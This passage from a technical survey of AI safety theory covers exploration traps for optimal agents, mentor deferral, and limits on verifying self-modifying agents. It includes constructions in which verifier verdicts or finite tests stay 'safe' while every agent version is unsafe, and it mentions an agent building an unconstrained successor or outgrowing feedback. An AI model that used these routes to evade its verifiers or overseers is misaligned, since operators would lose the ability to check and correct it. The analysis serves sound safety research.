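
where the weights $\gamma_k$ have a finite sum and $\Gamma_t$ is the sum from $t$ on. $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the highest value that any policy can achieve from that history.

A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment $\nu$ and with probability 1,

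$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\;\to\;0 .$$

An agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this gap over the first $t$ steps tends to zero. Such an agent can keep making bad choices forever, as long as they become rare enough.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from the agent's current history. Suppose a rover on a plateau earns 0.5 per step by staying there, and 0 forever if it drives over the edge. The bottom of the cliff is a trap, because no policy can reach a good outcome from there. Once the rover has fallen, its value and the optimal value are both 0, so it satisfies both definitions, even if it fell at the first step.

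Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that from any state the agent can reach any other by following some policy. Such an environment has no traps, so the agent can recover from any mistake.

### Why the agent has to try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that a careful agent can't become asymptotically optimal without ever risking a trap, provided that even the best actions don't bring the agent's value close to 1, the maximum, in the long run. They call this condition the No Heaven Assumption. It allows maximal rewards infinitely often, but not almost all the time.

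The main step is a lemma called "Try Everything". It states that if some recognisable situation recurs infinitely often, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out every computable course of action from that situation infinitely often. The proof for a single action goes as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries the action in that situation only $n-1$ times and then never again, although the situation keeps recurring.
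2. Consider a second environment that is identical to the real one until the $n$th try and gives maximal rewards forever after it. This environment is computable, so the agent's guarantee covers it.
3. The agent never makes the $n$th try, so its experience is the same in both environments.
4. In the second environment, the optimal value is 1 every time the situation recurs, because one more try leads to maximal rewards. The agent's own value stays below 1 by the No Heaven Assumption, so the gap doesn't vanish.
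5. The agent is therefore not strongly asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

For the rover, $n=1$ is enough. In some computable environment, driving over the edge earns a reward of 1 at every later step. A rover that never tried it would fall short by 0.5 forever in that environment, so it has to try, even if the real cliff is ordinary.

Let $E$ be any event, such as the destruction of the agent. Cohen and colleagues call $E$ *accessible infinitely often* if there is a recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and a computable course of action that, carried out for a fixed number of steps from that situation, causes $E$ with probability at least some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. By the lemma, the agent carries out this course of action infinitely often. The probability that $E$ has not happened after $N$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which tends to zero.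 With $\varepsilon=1\%$, this bound is about 0.004% after 1,000 attempts. This proves their Theorem 1, which states that with probability 1, $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible.

If $E$ is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the agent "destroyed" in the first case and "incapacitated" in the second. They deliberately leave open what counts as destruction, because the proof works for any definition, such as all future rewards being 0. They justify the word "incapacitated" by saying that an advanced agent in the real world that can't even destroy itself must have lost a great deal of its capacity. But destruction could also become inaccessible because someone built an indestructible fence along the edge, and then the rover would count as incapacitated even though it could still do its work. So the theorem doesn't show that every such agent ends up destroyed or unable to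 function. $E$ could also be harm to something else, such as a collision with a crewed station, which the agent would eventually cause unless something put it permanently out of reach.

The theorem for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker because it requires the dangerous opportunity to come up in a positive fraction of all steps, such as every tenth one. An opportunity that comes up only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is too rare for the theorem to apply, even though it comes up infinitely often.

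The proof assumes that the agent must do well in every computable environment, including ones where going over a cliff leads to paradise. A designer who could rule out those environments in advance could build a rover that never goes over the edge. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

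### Regret and the possibility of recovery

Sublinear regret is a stricter standard than asymptotic optimality, and it takes the fall into account. An agent's *regret* after $T$ steps is the total reward the best policy would have earned from the beginning, minus the agent's own total. If regret is *sublinear*, the average loss per step tends to zero. The fallen rover loses 0.5 per step forever, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$ and is not sublinear.

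No agent can guarantee sublinear regret in all environments with traps. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent starts by choosing between two actions. One leads to a state with high reward forever and the other to a state with low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Let the rewards be 1 and 0, and suppose the agent chooses action $a$ with probability $p$. Over $T$ steps, its expected regret is $(1-p)(T-1)$ if $a$ leads to Heaven and $p(T-1)$ if $a$ leads to Hell. Whatever $p$ is, one of these is at least $(T-1)/2$, which is linear in $T$. Yet in either case the agent is asymptotically optimal from the second step on, because its later actions can't change its reward.

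Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, connects asymptotic optimality to regret by assuming that the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes. One agent he studies uses Thompson sampling. From time to time, it draws one possible environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts optimally for that environment for a while. Leike proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal and therefore has sublinear regret in recoverable environments.

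If a crane could lift the rover back onto the plateau within 100 steps, the rover would lose at most 50 units of reward per fall. If it drove over the edge $\sqrt T$ times in $T$ steps, it would lose at most $50\sqrt T$ in total. That is at most 0.05 per step after a million steps, and this bound keeps shrinking as $T$ grows. Without the crane, the rover loses 0.5 on every remaining step after a single fall.

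Standard regret bounds depend on the same condition through a number called the *diameter*, $d$, which is roughly how many steps it takes to get from one state to any other. Leike cites a bound of order $dS\sqrt{At}$, up to logarithmic factors, on regret after $t$ steps in an ergodic environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions. If the environment has a trap, $d$ is infinite because the agent can never get out, and the bound no longer limits regret.

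### What a verifier can learn without acting

A verifier that reads code can learn about a dangerous action without performing it, by simulating the rover's program and an accurate model of the cliff. Its difficulty is computational, and an oracle for the halting problem would remove it. Such an oracle wouldn't help the exploring agent, because the theorem holds even for agents with unlimited computing power. The agent lacks a fact about its environment, and in the cases the proof considers, it can only get this fact by trying the action.

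The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is stronger than the verifier argument in one respect. The verifier argument shows that a complete gate releases at least one unsafe program, but not how common such programs are. The theorem applies to every asymptotically optimal agent, in every environment that satisfies their assumption, with probability 1. It is also narrower, because it covers only agents guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. An agent trained for one well-understood factory has no such guarantee, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

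An agent can also give up the guarantee of eventual optimality. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior over environments, may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to it never giving a reward. At the first step, trying the second action is worth 0.5875 with a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent should explore. But if it tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the action never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent never tries again and misses the higher reward if it becomes available at step 200.

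Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable given their theorem. But it doesn't guarantee safety, because an agent with a different prior might be confident that the cliff leads to paradise.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

If exploration destroys the agent, someone who knows the dangers could explore in its place. Cohen and colleagues construct an agent called Mentee that hands control to a mentor whenever it needs to explore, and otherwise maximises expected reward according to its current beliefs. The designers must trust the mentor not to cause the harm they are worried about, but the mentor need not be especially good at the task.

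Mentee starts with probabilities for the possible environments and for the possible policies of its mentor. It hands over control with probability

$$\beta=\sum_{m=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\sum_{0\leq k<m}\min\left(1,\;\frac{\eta\,I_{m,k}}{m}\right),$$

where $I_{m,k}$ is the amount of information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from watching the mentor for $m$ steps, and $\eta$ is a constant. (Early on, the inner sum leaves out any $k$ that would reach back before the start.) The inner sum is at most $m$, so $\beta$ is at most the sum of all the fractions $1/(m(m+1))$, which is 1. The formula includes expectations from earlier steps so that the mentor has a real chance of staying in control for all $m$ steps.

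Provided that rewards in the distant future carry little weight, the probability $\beta$ that Mentee defers to the mentor tends to zero, and in the long run Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's. Both results hold with probability 1. $\beta$ tends to zero because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so can gain only a finite amount of information. If $\beta$ kept returning to 10%, say, Mentee would expect to learn a fixed amount each time, and the total would be infinite.

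The experiment used a 10 by 10 grid with walls, dispensers that pay a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, and traps that give −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 6.7% of steps. Assuming that the mentor knows every trap is generous, because few people supervising an AI system in an unfamiliar setting would.

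Mentee's guarantee has two gaps. First, as Cohen and colleagues point out, only the exploration is safe. Mentee may still enter a trap while maximising reward, because it has generalised badly from what it has seen. Second, the theorem compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's current history. If Mentee is already in a trap, a mentor who took over there would do no better, so Mentee meets the standard trivially, as the fallen rover does.

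### Making the agent pessimistic about anything new

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses the first gap. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$ for some large $L$. A mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to receiving $-L$ from now on, its value is at most $1-q(L+1)$, so the mentor takes over once $q\geq 2/(L+1)$, which is 0.2% for $L=999$.

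The agent uses a universal prior, which includes environments that behave as before until some event $E$ first happens and then give $-L$ forever. As long as $E$ hasn't happened, no experience can rule them out. They are the counterpart of the imaginary environments in the Try Everything lemma, with a punishment in place of the paradise. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L\;\geq\;2^{K(E)+C},$$

then the agent never triggers $E$ before one of its mentors has done so. $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$, and $C$ is a constant. This protection holds at every step and doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs having converged.

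This approach has serious drawbacks. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe a catastrophe, $L$ has to be at least $2^{1000}$. The bound on the expected number of times the agent defers for safety grows in proportion to $L$, so it is finite but can be enormous. The agent also avoids harmless novelties, including achievements beyond its mentors' abilities, and it is not computable. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might build a successor without its safety constraints, which a mentor may be unable to stop.

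The agent also hands control to its mentors at random times to learn from them, and these handovers become rare only slowly. At step $t$ it starts one with probability $t^{-1/3}$ and lets the mentor act for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, mentors would still take about 70% of the steps around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion. In return, the agent does about as well as its best mentor would from the same position, except on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero.

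### How many questions it takes to avoid catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how often an agent must consult a mentor to stay safe. At each step the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either acts or asks the mentor. Its payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it throughout. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. Small risks add up over many steps, so a low average risk isn't enough, as with the 2% target in Lu's experiment. The goal is therefore for total regret to approach zero as the planned number of steps $T$ grows, while the share of steps on which the agent asks for help also approaches zero.

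They assume *local generalisation*, which means that following the mentor's advice for a similar input adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs ($L$ is now a constant of proportionality). Their first theorem shows that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent knows all the inputs in advance.

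The construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk of catastrophe, and advice about one section doesn't help the agent in the others. With $L=1$, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored, and the agent can only guess in those. It will guess wrong about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

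A mentor helps only if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. The positive theorem requires the agent to know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. This class must have a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every possible combination of two actions. For rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than $c$", this number is 1, because no such rule brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one. The inputs must also be spread out enough not to concentrate on a few hard cases. If an adversary picks them one by one, the class must instead have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition that these braking rules fail.

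The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that contradict the mentor, which keeps the number of mistakes small. Before taking an action, it also asks for help if the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor advised that action, which keeps the loss from each mistake small. For inputs described by $n$ numbers, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic and problem-dependent factors.

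The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn rewards in an environment with irreversible transitions, where the next state depends only on the current state and action. It closes the second gap in Mentee's guarantee by comparing the agent with a mentor who makes a separate run from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$. The proof shows that total regret is at most $T+1$ times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, so an algorithm that avoids catastrophe well enough also has low total regret. Regret and the number of questions are then both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, again apart from logarithms and other factors, so the average loss per step and the share of steps with a question both tend to zero as $T$ grows.

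They tend to zero very slowly if the inputs have many dimensions. The table gives the value of this power for a million steps.

| Dimensions $n$ | Power of $T$ | Value for $T=1{,}000{,}000$ | Share of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 31,623 | 3% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 533,670 | 53% |
| 100 | 201/202 | about 934,000 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the share falls to 1% only after $10^{44}$ steps, because the agent has to ask about every region of the input space and the number of regions grows exponentially with the dimension. Plaut and colleagues suggest that examples collected beforehand could reduce the number of questions considerably. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is; without one, the agent could mistake a new situation for a familiar one and not ask.

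### Caution without a mentor

The 2025 paper *Learning When Not to Learn* covers the case in which a single action can do arbitrarily large harm and the agent has no mentor to ask. It gives a cautious algorithm that can abstain from acting, and proves sublinear regret as long as the inputs come from one fixed distribution. An agent that can always abstain is in a better position than one facing Heaven or Hell, where every available action is risky.

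An agent can also prepare for the worst environment it considers possible, without assigning a single probability to the danger. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this approach on a choice between two actions, one of which may be a trap. An ordinary Bayesian agent relies on its prior probability that the world is risky, and Thompson sampling only slightly reduces the losses when that probability is wrong. The worst-case agent doesn't need such a probability, but its caution leads to substantially higher regret when the world is relatively safe.

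## When the agent rewrites itself, there may be no final verdict

In the results so far, the program that the verifier examines and the environment that the agent explores both stay fixed, so there is one right answer to which verdicts or beliefs can converge. An agent that edits its own code changes the program while the verifier is still checking it, as the coding agents in *Mendel Gödel Machine* already do in a modest way. A verdict on the old code may then be correct and final but not describe the program now running.

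### The evolution trace

Gumbau Mezquita describes self-modification with a *transition operator*, a computable function $\Phi$ that takes the code of any program and returns the code of its successor. From a first version $x_0$ we get the *evolution trace*

$$x_0,\;x_1,\;x_2,\;\ldots\qquad\text{with}\qquad x_{t+1}=\Phi(x_t).$$

$\Phi$ must return a successor for every program but is otherwise unrestricted. One step can correct a typo or replace the whole program. The successor depends only on the current code, so what the agent has learned can affect its next rewrite only if it is stored in that code.

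Each version is an ordinary program that computes one fixed function. The system computes one function at one time and another later, but, as Gumbau Mezquita points out, no function changes along the trace.

Call a version safe if it would never perform the harmful action $H$, supposing it were never replaced. Let $c_t$ be 1 if version $t$ is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. A limiting verifier $g$ gives verdicts $g(x_t,0), g(x_t,1), g(x_t,2),\ldots$ on version $t$, and these converge to $c_t$. This guarantee applies to each version separately and doesn't ensure that the sequence $c_0,c_1,c_2,\ldots$ converges.

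### What may stop changing

There are four cases:

- **The code stops changing.** From some version on, $\Phi$ returns the same program it received.
- **The behaviour stops changing.** The agent keeps editing its code, but every new version computes the same function as the one before. An agent that forever renames its variables is an example. Gumbau Mezquita calls this *semantic stasis*.
- **Only the safety status stops changing.** The versions keep behaving differently, but from some version on they are all safe or all unsafe.
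- **Nothing stops changing.** Safe and unsafe versions keep alternating, regularly or irregularly.

It is easy to tell when the code has stopped changing. Each version depends only on the one before it, so if two versions in a row are identical, all later versions will be too. From then on the verifier has a fixed program to examine, and everything in the earlier sections applies to it.

Some agents may have a reason not to modify themselves. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) considers agents that choose actions by a utility function, a numerical measure of how good an outcome is. If an agent takes the effects of self-modification into account and judges the future by its current utility function, it will not modify itself. An agent built to maximise its utility at each moment does have an incentive to modify itself. The result assumes that the agent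 knows what its modifications will lead to. According to the paper, this stability also helps little if the original utility function is bad.

Recognising that the agent's behaviour has stopped changing is much harder, because no algorithm can decide for every two programs whether they compute the same function. For example, a new version might behave exactly like the old one unless some background computation halts.

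A program's status, meaning whether it has a required property, can be provably constant while its behaviour changes forever. Gumbau Mezquita concludes instead that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only if the behaviour eventually stops changing. He bases this on a theorem that, for certain operators, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status survives the next rewrite. Suppose that the output 7 triggers $H$, and that a program has the required property if it gives at least one output and never outputs 7. Let $\Phi$ add 2 to every output of a program. The theorem covers this operator, since a program that always outputs 5 has the property and its successor doesn't. But if the first version always outputs 0, its successors always output 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on. No two versions behave alike, yet all of them provably have the property, because every output is even and 7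 is odd. As with fixed programs, the theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a particular case.

### An agent that is safe in every other version

If nothing stops changing, a verdict on "the agent" has nothing to converge to. Suppose each version carries a number in its code. If the number is even, the program takes measurements forever. If it is odd, the program takes ten measurements and then performs $H$. The operator $\Phi$ raises the number by one and leaves all other programs as they are. Starting from 0, the statuses are

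$$1,\;0,\;1,\;0,\;1,\;0,\;\ldots$$

A verifier that knows how these programs work can judge each version just by looking at the number, so its verdict on that version is final at the first stage. Even an oracle for the halting problem wouldn't improve on this. But the agent itself has no final status, because every safe version is followed by an unsafe one.

The earlier agent with the switch had a last flip because its code limited the number of flips, but here the limit in the code keeps growing, so there is never a last flip.

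We can instead ask a question that has an answer, such as what share of all versions is safe. This share converges to one half, but knowing it doesn't help us decide whether to let the agent continue.

### A running verdict that converges to the wrong answer

In the alternating example, all the verdicts are right but they don't converge. In other cases, verdicts can converge even though every one of them is wrong.

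The versions are numbered from 1, and version $t$ performs $H$ at its step $2t$. The verifier simulates one step per stage and outputs "safe" until it sees $H$, so it needs $2t$ stages to detect that version $t$ is unsafe. But it has only $t$ stages before version $t+1$ arrives and it switches to that version. In the table, S means "safe", U means "unsafe", and bold marks the verifier's last verdict on each version.

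| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | **S** | U | U | U | U | U | U | U | U |
| Version 2 | S | **S** | S | U | U | U | U | U | U |
| Version 3 | S | S | **S** | S | S | U | U | U | U |
| Version 4 | S | S | S | **S** | S | S | S | U | U |

Each row ends in U, as the guarantee of a limiting verifier requires. But the operators see only the bold verdicts, which run down the diagonal and are all "safe". In symbols,

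$$\lim_{s\to\infty} g(x_t,s)=0\ \text{ for every } t,\qquad\text{but}\qquad \lim_{t\to\infty} g(x_t,t)=1.$$

The limit on the left is for a fixed version of the agent, which the verifier examines for longer and longer. The limit on the right follows the trace, so the version changes with the stage. Convergence for every fixed version therefore implies nothing about the verdicts along the trace. The operators might even find the record reassuring, because the verifier's verdict on the agent has never changed.

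In this example, $2t$ stages would be enough for version $t$. In general, the running verdict is right from some version on if the verifier gives each later version at least its settling time. But no computable schedule is long enough for every trace. If the verifier gives version $t$ a computable number $b(t)$ of stages, there is a trace in which each version $t$ performs $H$ at step $b(t)+1$, and the running verdict is again "safe" forever.

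Gumbau Mezquita constructs a similar trace with test inputs in place of stages. The test set for version $t$ consists of inputs 0 to $t$. Version $t$ answers these inputs correctly and all others incorrectly, so it passes all its tests but fails on input $t+1$. The next test set includes $t+1$, but the next version answers that input correctly and fails on $t+2$. He extends the construction to every scheme that inspects a finite set of inputs, chosen in advance for each version, and accepts any program that passes on all of them.

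He says such a trace is unlikely to arise by accident. But an agent that only ever patched the failures found by the latest tests would produce something very similar without trying to deceive anyone.

A verifier could do better by going back to old versions. If it kept simulating version 50 after the agent replaced it, it would find $H$ at step 100, and after enough such findings the operators would have good reason to distrust the next "safe" verdict. But each finding concerns a version the agent has already replaced, so it doesn't settle whether the current version has the same fault, which the agent may have repaired.

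### Why nobody can determine in the limit whether the status settles

No limiting verifier can determine, for every trace, whether the status ever stops changing. Such a verifier would examine the whole trace and eventually settle on the right answer, but none exists even for traces in which every status is easy to compute.

To see this, take any program $e$ that lists numbers, at most one per step, and may or may not stop finding new ones. Let version $t$ of the agent run $e$ for $t$ steps and count the different numbers listed so far. If the count is even, the version takes measurements forever, and if it is odd, the version performs $H$. The status flips whenever the set gains a new member, so

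$$c_0,c_1,c_2,\ldots\ \text{settles}\iff e\text{ lists only finitely many numbers}.$$

For example, $e$ could search for Fermat primes, which are primes of the form $2^{2^n}+1$. Five are known: 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537. The status starts at "safe" and flips with each prime found, so after five flips it is "unsafe". It will flip again if there is a sixth. Anyone can work out the status of a given version by running the search for long enough, but nobody knows whether a sixth Fermat prime exists, so nobody knows whether the present status is final.

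Suppose a limiting verifier could determine, for every $e$, whether the status settles. Given a program that answers an operator's questions, we could let $e$ list $n$ when the program gives its $n$th answer. The list is infinite if and only if the program always answers again, so we would have a limiting verifier for "always answers the operator again". The recursion theorem has already ruled out such a verifier.

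FIN, the set of programs that list only finitely many numbers, is a standard example in computability theory. It belongs to $\Sigma_2$, since a program is in FIN if there is a stage $a$ such that nothing new appears at any later stage $b$. But it doesn't belong to $\Pi_2$, and the limit lemma requires both. Miller's *Lecture notes in Computability Theory* (2008) discusses FIN directly after Post's theorem, the part of the limit lemma that links $\Sigma_2\cap\Pi_2$ to the halting oracle.

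A procedure can still provide half of the guarantee by reporting "still changing" whenever the status flips and "settled" at every other stage. If the status settles, the reports eventually stay at "settled". If it never settles, the procedure reports "still changing" infinitely often, but there may be enormous stretches of "settled" in between. An oracle for the halting problem would also confirm only one of the two answers. One could ask it, for each version in turn, whether any later status differs from that version's status. The first "no" would prove that the status has settled, but if the status never settles, the questions would go on forever.

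The operators may care only about whether the agent ends up safe, but this question is no easier. Suppose a version is unsafe exactly when $e$ finds a new number at that step. Then all versions from some point on are safe if and only if the list is finite.

### The objection that a self-modifying agent is one fixed process

One might reply that the program never really changes, because the computer follows the same rules throughout and a rewrite is just another operation on its memory. We could then treat the whole process, rewrites included, as a single program and apply the argument about fixed programs.

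Lu gives this idea an exact form. An *effective revision system* has a finite starting configuration $s_0(x)$, which one can compute from the input $x$, and one computable rule $T$ such that

$$s_{t+1}(x)=T(s_t(x)).$$

The configuration contains everything that can change. In an AI agent this includes the program that solves tasks, the memory, the stored data, the training procedure, the tests, and the improver, which is the code that writes the next version. Lu's Theorem C.1 has three parts:

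1. If the process stops on every input with the correct yes-or-no answer to some question, then an ordinary algorithm decides that question.
2. This remains true if the process generates and tests its own candidate programs, rewrites its improver, and chooses which program to run. There need not be any fixed limit on the number of revisions.
3. If a computable construction produces a program at every stage, then each of these programs that always gives an answer decides something that an ordinary algorithm can decide.

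The proof uses a single machine that computes $s_0(x)$, applies $T$ one step at a time, and prints the answer when the process stops. The proof is the same whether a step changes the data, the improver or the interpreter that runs the improver, because all three are parts of the configuration. If the agent also consults an outside source, such as a teacher, a database or a tape of random numbers, the theorem holds relative to that source.

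It follows that no amount of self-revision lets an agent solve the halting problem, but this doesn't limit how useful the agent can become. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps adding to a table of answers, so it can answer more and more questions quickly. This can go on indefinitely, even though an ordinary algorithm could have computed every answer.

The theorem gives verification a fixed object again. Once we specify the first version, the operator and the environment, the run from the first version is one unchanging process, which either does harm at some point or never does. The simple limiting verifier for "never performs $H$" works for this process too, and the argument against relying on convergence applies with the same premises.

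The question about the current version is separate, and its answer may still have no limit. For example, if the alternating agent's first odd version runs long enough to take ten measurements, the run does harm and the verdict on the whole run is permanently "unsafe", but $c_t$ keeps alternating.

The answers to the two questions can differ in either direction. Suppose again that version $t$ performs $H$ at its step $2t$. If the agent replaces version $t$ after $t$ of its own steps, no version reaches its harmful step, so the run does no harm although every version is unsafe. If the agent computes three steps in the time the verifier needs for one stage, version 1 runs for three steps before it is replaced and performs $H$ at the second.

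A run can also do harm even when every version is safe on its own. Suppose an agent controls a chemical plant that explodes if two particular valves are open at once. Version 1 opens one valve and then only monitors the plant. Version 2 opens the other valve and then only monitors the plant. Either version would run forever without an accident if it started with both valves closed. But version 2 starts with the first valve already open, so it causes an explosion when it opens the second. To catch this, the verifier has to examine the whole run and include the state of the plant in the configuration.

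Operators who inspect the agent at version 1,000 can't change what earlier versions did, so they want to know whether the run will do harm from now on. The answer changes at most once along the trace, from "yes" to "no", because harm that lies ahead of version 1,001 also lies ahead of version 1,000. So, unlike $c_t$, it always has a limit. The limit is "no" exactly if the agent performs $H$ only finitely often, which is again not decidable in the limit. The answer can become "no" because the one possible catastrophe has already happened, much as the fallen rover became optimal at the bottom of the cliff.

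All of this depends on a specified environment. Lu notes that the specification must be expanded if the environment changes outside anyone's control. If a rewrite depends on outside data, the agent's first version no longer determines the run. Two copies of the same agent that receive different emails may rewrite themselves differently, and one may do harm while the other doesn't.

We could instead ask whether any possible sequence of inputs leads to harm. This question also has a fixed answer, and a verifier can search through all finite sequences for a harmful one. But an agent fails this test if a single bizarre series of messages would make it rewrite itself into something dangerous, even if nobody will ever send those messages.

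### Learning a target that keeps moving

Researchers in inductive inference, the field that grew out of Gold's work, have studied a similar problem. In Gold's setting, the function the learner tries to identify never changes. In *Predictive Learning Models for Concept Drift* (1998; journal version 2001), Case, Jain and colleagues let the function change from time to time, possibly infinitely often. They require only that each function stay in place for some minimum number of steps, which they call its *permanence*.

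A learner can't converge to one final guess here, so Case and colleagues measure success by how often its predictions are correct, how densely the correct ones occur, and how well a gambler would do by betting on them. They establish optimal or nearly optimal bounds on how much permanence a learner needs for several classes of functions, including polynomials of bounded degree and the languages accepted by finite automata of bounded size. For some classes, learners can do considerably better if the target moves among only finitely many possibilities.

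For example, suppose the learner sees the values of a linear function at 0, 1, 2 and so on, and predicts each new value by extending the line through the last two. After the function changes, the next two predictions may be wrong. The predictions are then right until the next change, because the last two values both come from the new line. If every line lasts at least 100 steps, at least 98% of predictions are correct in the long run, but if lines may last as few as two steps, every prediction can be wrong.

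For a verifier, permanence is how long a version stays in place, and the two mistaken predictions correspond to the settling time. Each version has to last longer than the verdict on it takes to settle. For straight lines two values are always enough, but for an undecidable property no computable permanence is long enough for every program, because such a permanence would be a computable modulus. In the table above, versions last $t$ stages but need $2t$.

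Statistical learning theory has similar results for random data. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) bounds the learner's error rate at each moment in terms of how fast the target has been changing. A standard method fits only the most recent examples. Old examples may be out of date and a few recent ones may be unrepresentative, so choosing how many to use requires knowing how fast the target changes. The paper's method adapts without being given this rate, but the bound is still higher when the target changes faster.

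These guarantees are useful for tasks like forecasting sales, where a steady rate of errors is tolerable. But they are weaker than Gold's, which limits the errors to a finite number. If the target never stops moving, the agent can keep making errors forever, and one of them may lead to an irreversible action.

### Rewrites that make learning impossible

In these studies the target changes but the learner's method is fixed. An agent that rewrites itself can also change how it learns. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask which of these changes preserve the conditions for learning.

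The agent can modify five parts of itself: the learning algorithm, the class of models it chooses from, the architecture, the hardware or virtual machine, and the procedure that selects modifications. It makes a modification exactly when it can prove that its utility will increase immediately. The question is whether self-modification preserves *distribution-free learnability*, which means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough, whatever distribution they come from.

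The answer depends on the VC dimension, the measure of a class's flexibility that also appeared in the results on asking a mentor for help. Wang and colleagues prove that learnability survives if and only if there is one finite bound $K$ on the VC dimension of all the classes the agent can reach. With such a bound, a number of examples of order

$$\frac{K+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, is enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best available error rate with probability $1-\delta$. Without one, the agent can reach classes of every dimension $k$. Learning in a class of dimension $k$ takes at least on the order of $k/\varepsilon$ examples in the worst case, so no fixed number is enough for all of them.

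The paper also describes conditions under which the agent is certain to cross this boundary. Suppose some modification is always available that raises the VC dimension by at least one and fits all the current data. Suppose also that utility never falls when the fit improves, and strictly rises with the VC dimension. Then every such modification provably increases utility, so the agent accepts one after another without end.

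The braking rules from earlier, "brake if the obstacle is closer than $c$", have VC dimension 1, and a few examples are enough to learn a good value of $c$. Lookup tables with a separate entry for every distance can fit the same examples perfectly and have a far higher VC dimension, so this agent would prefer them. But a table's entries for distances that weren't in the examples are arbitrary, so the agent may fail to brake at those distances.

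The assumption that utility rewards capacity for its own sake is a strong one, since a designer would have little reason to include such a bonus. Wang and colleagues reply that the boundary doesn't depend on this bonus, because any agent free to increase its capacity can cross the boundary unless something imposes a cap. They are right that the agent can cross, but the proof that it will cross still needs the bonus.

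Every version in the theorem may have a finite VC dimension, so enough data would make each one reliable. The guarantee fails only along the trace, where the required number of examples can grow faster than the agent's data. The agent then always has too few examples for its current class, just as the verifier always moves to the next version before its verdict on the current one has settled.

Learning can still succeed in practice without the guarantee. Large neural networks often generalise well even though their capacity is far greater than these bounds would allow. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the risk builds up over hundreds of modifications. In their experiment, an agent that expanded its model class without a limit ended with a test loss of 0.409, while one with a cap ended with 0.350, about 14% lower. A finite experiment can't show what happens under unlimited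 growth, and the gap in a real system could be larger or smaller.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to the oversight of AI agents. It treats human feedback, adversarial testing and run-time guardrails as signals for learning or control. People can supply only finitely many corrections. An agent whose capacity outgrows them may comply with every correction and still behave badly in cases nobody corrected. An agent may also optimise itself into a form that later feedback can hardly change.

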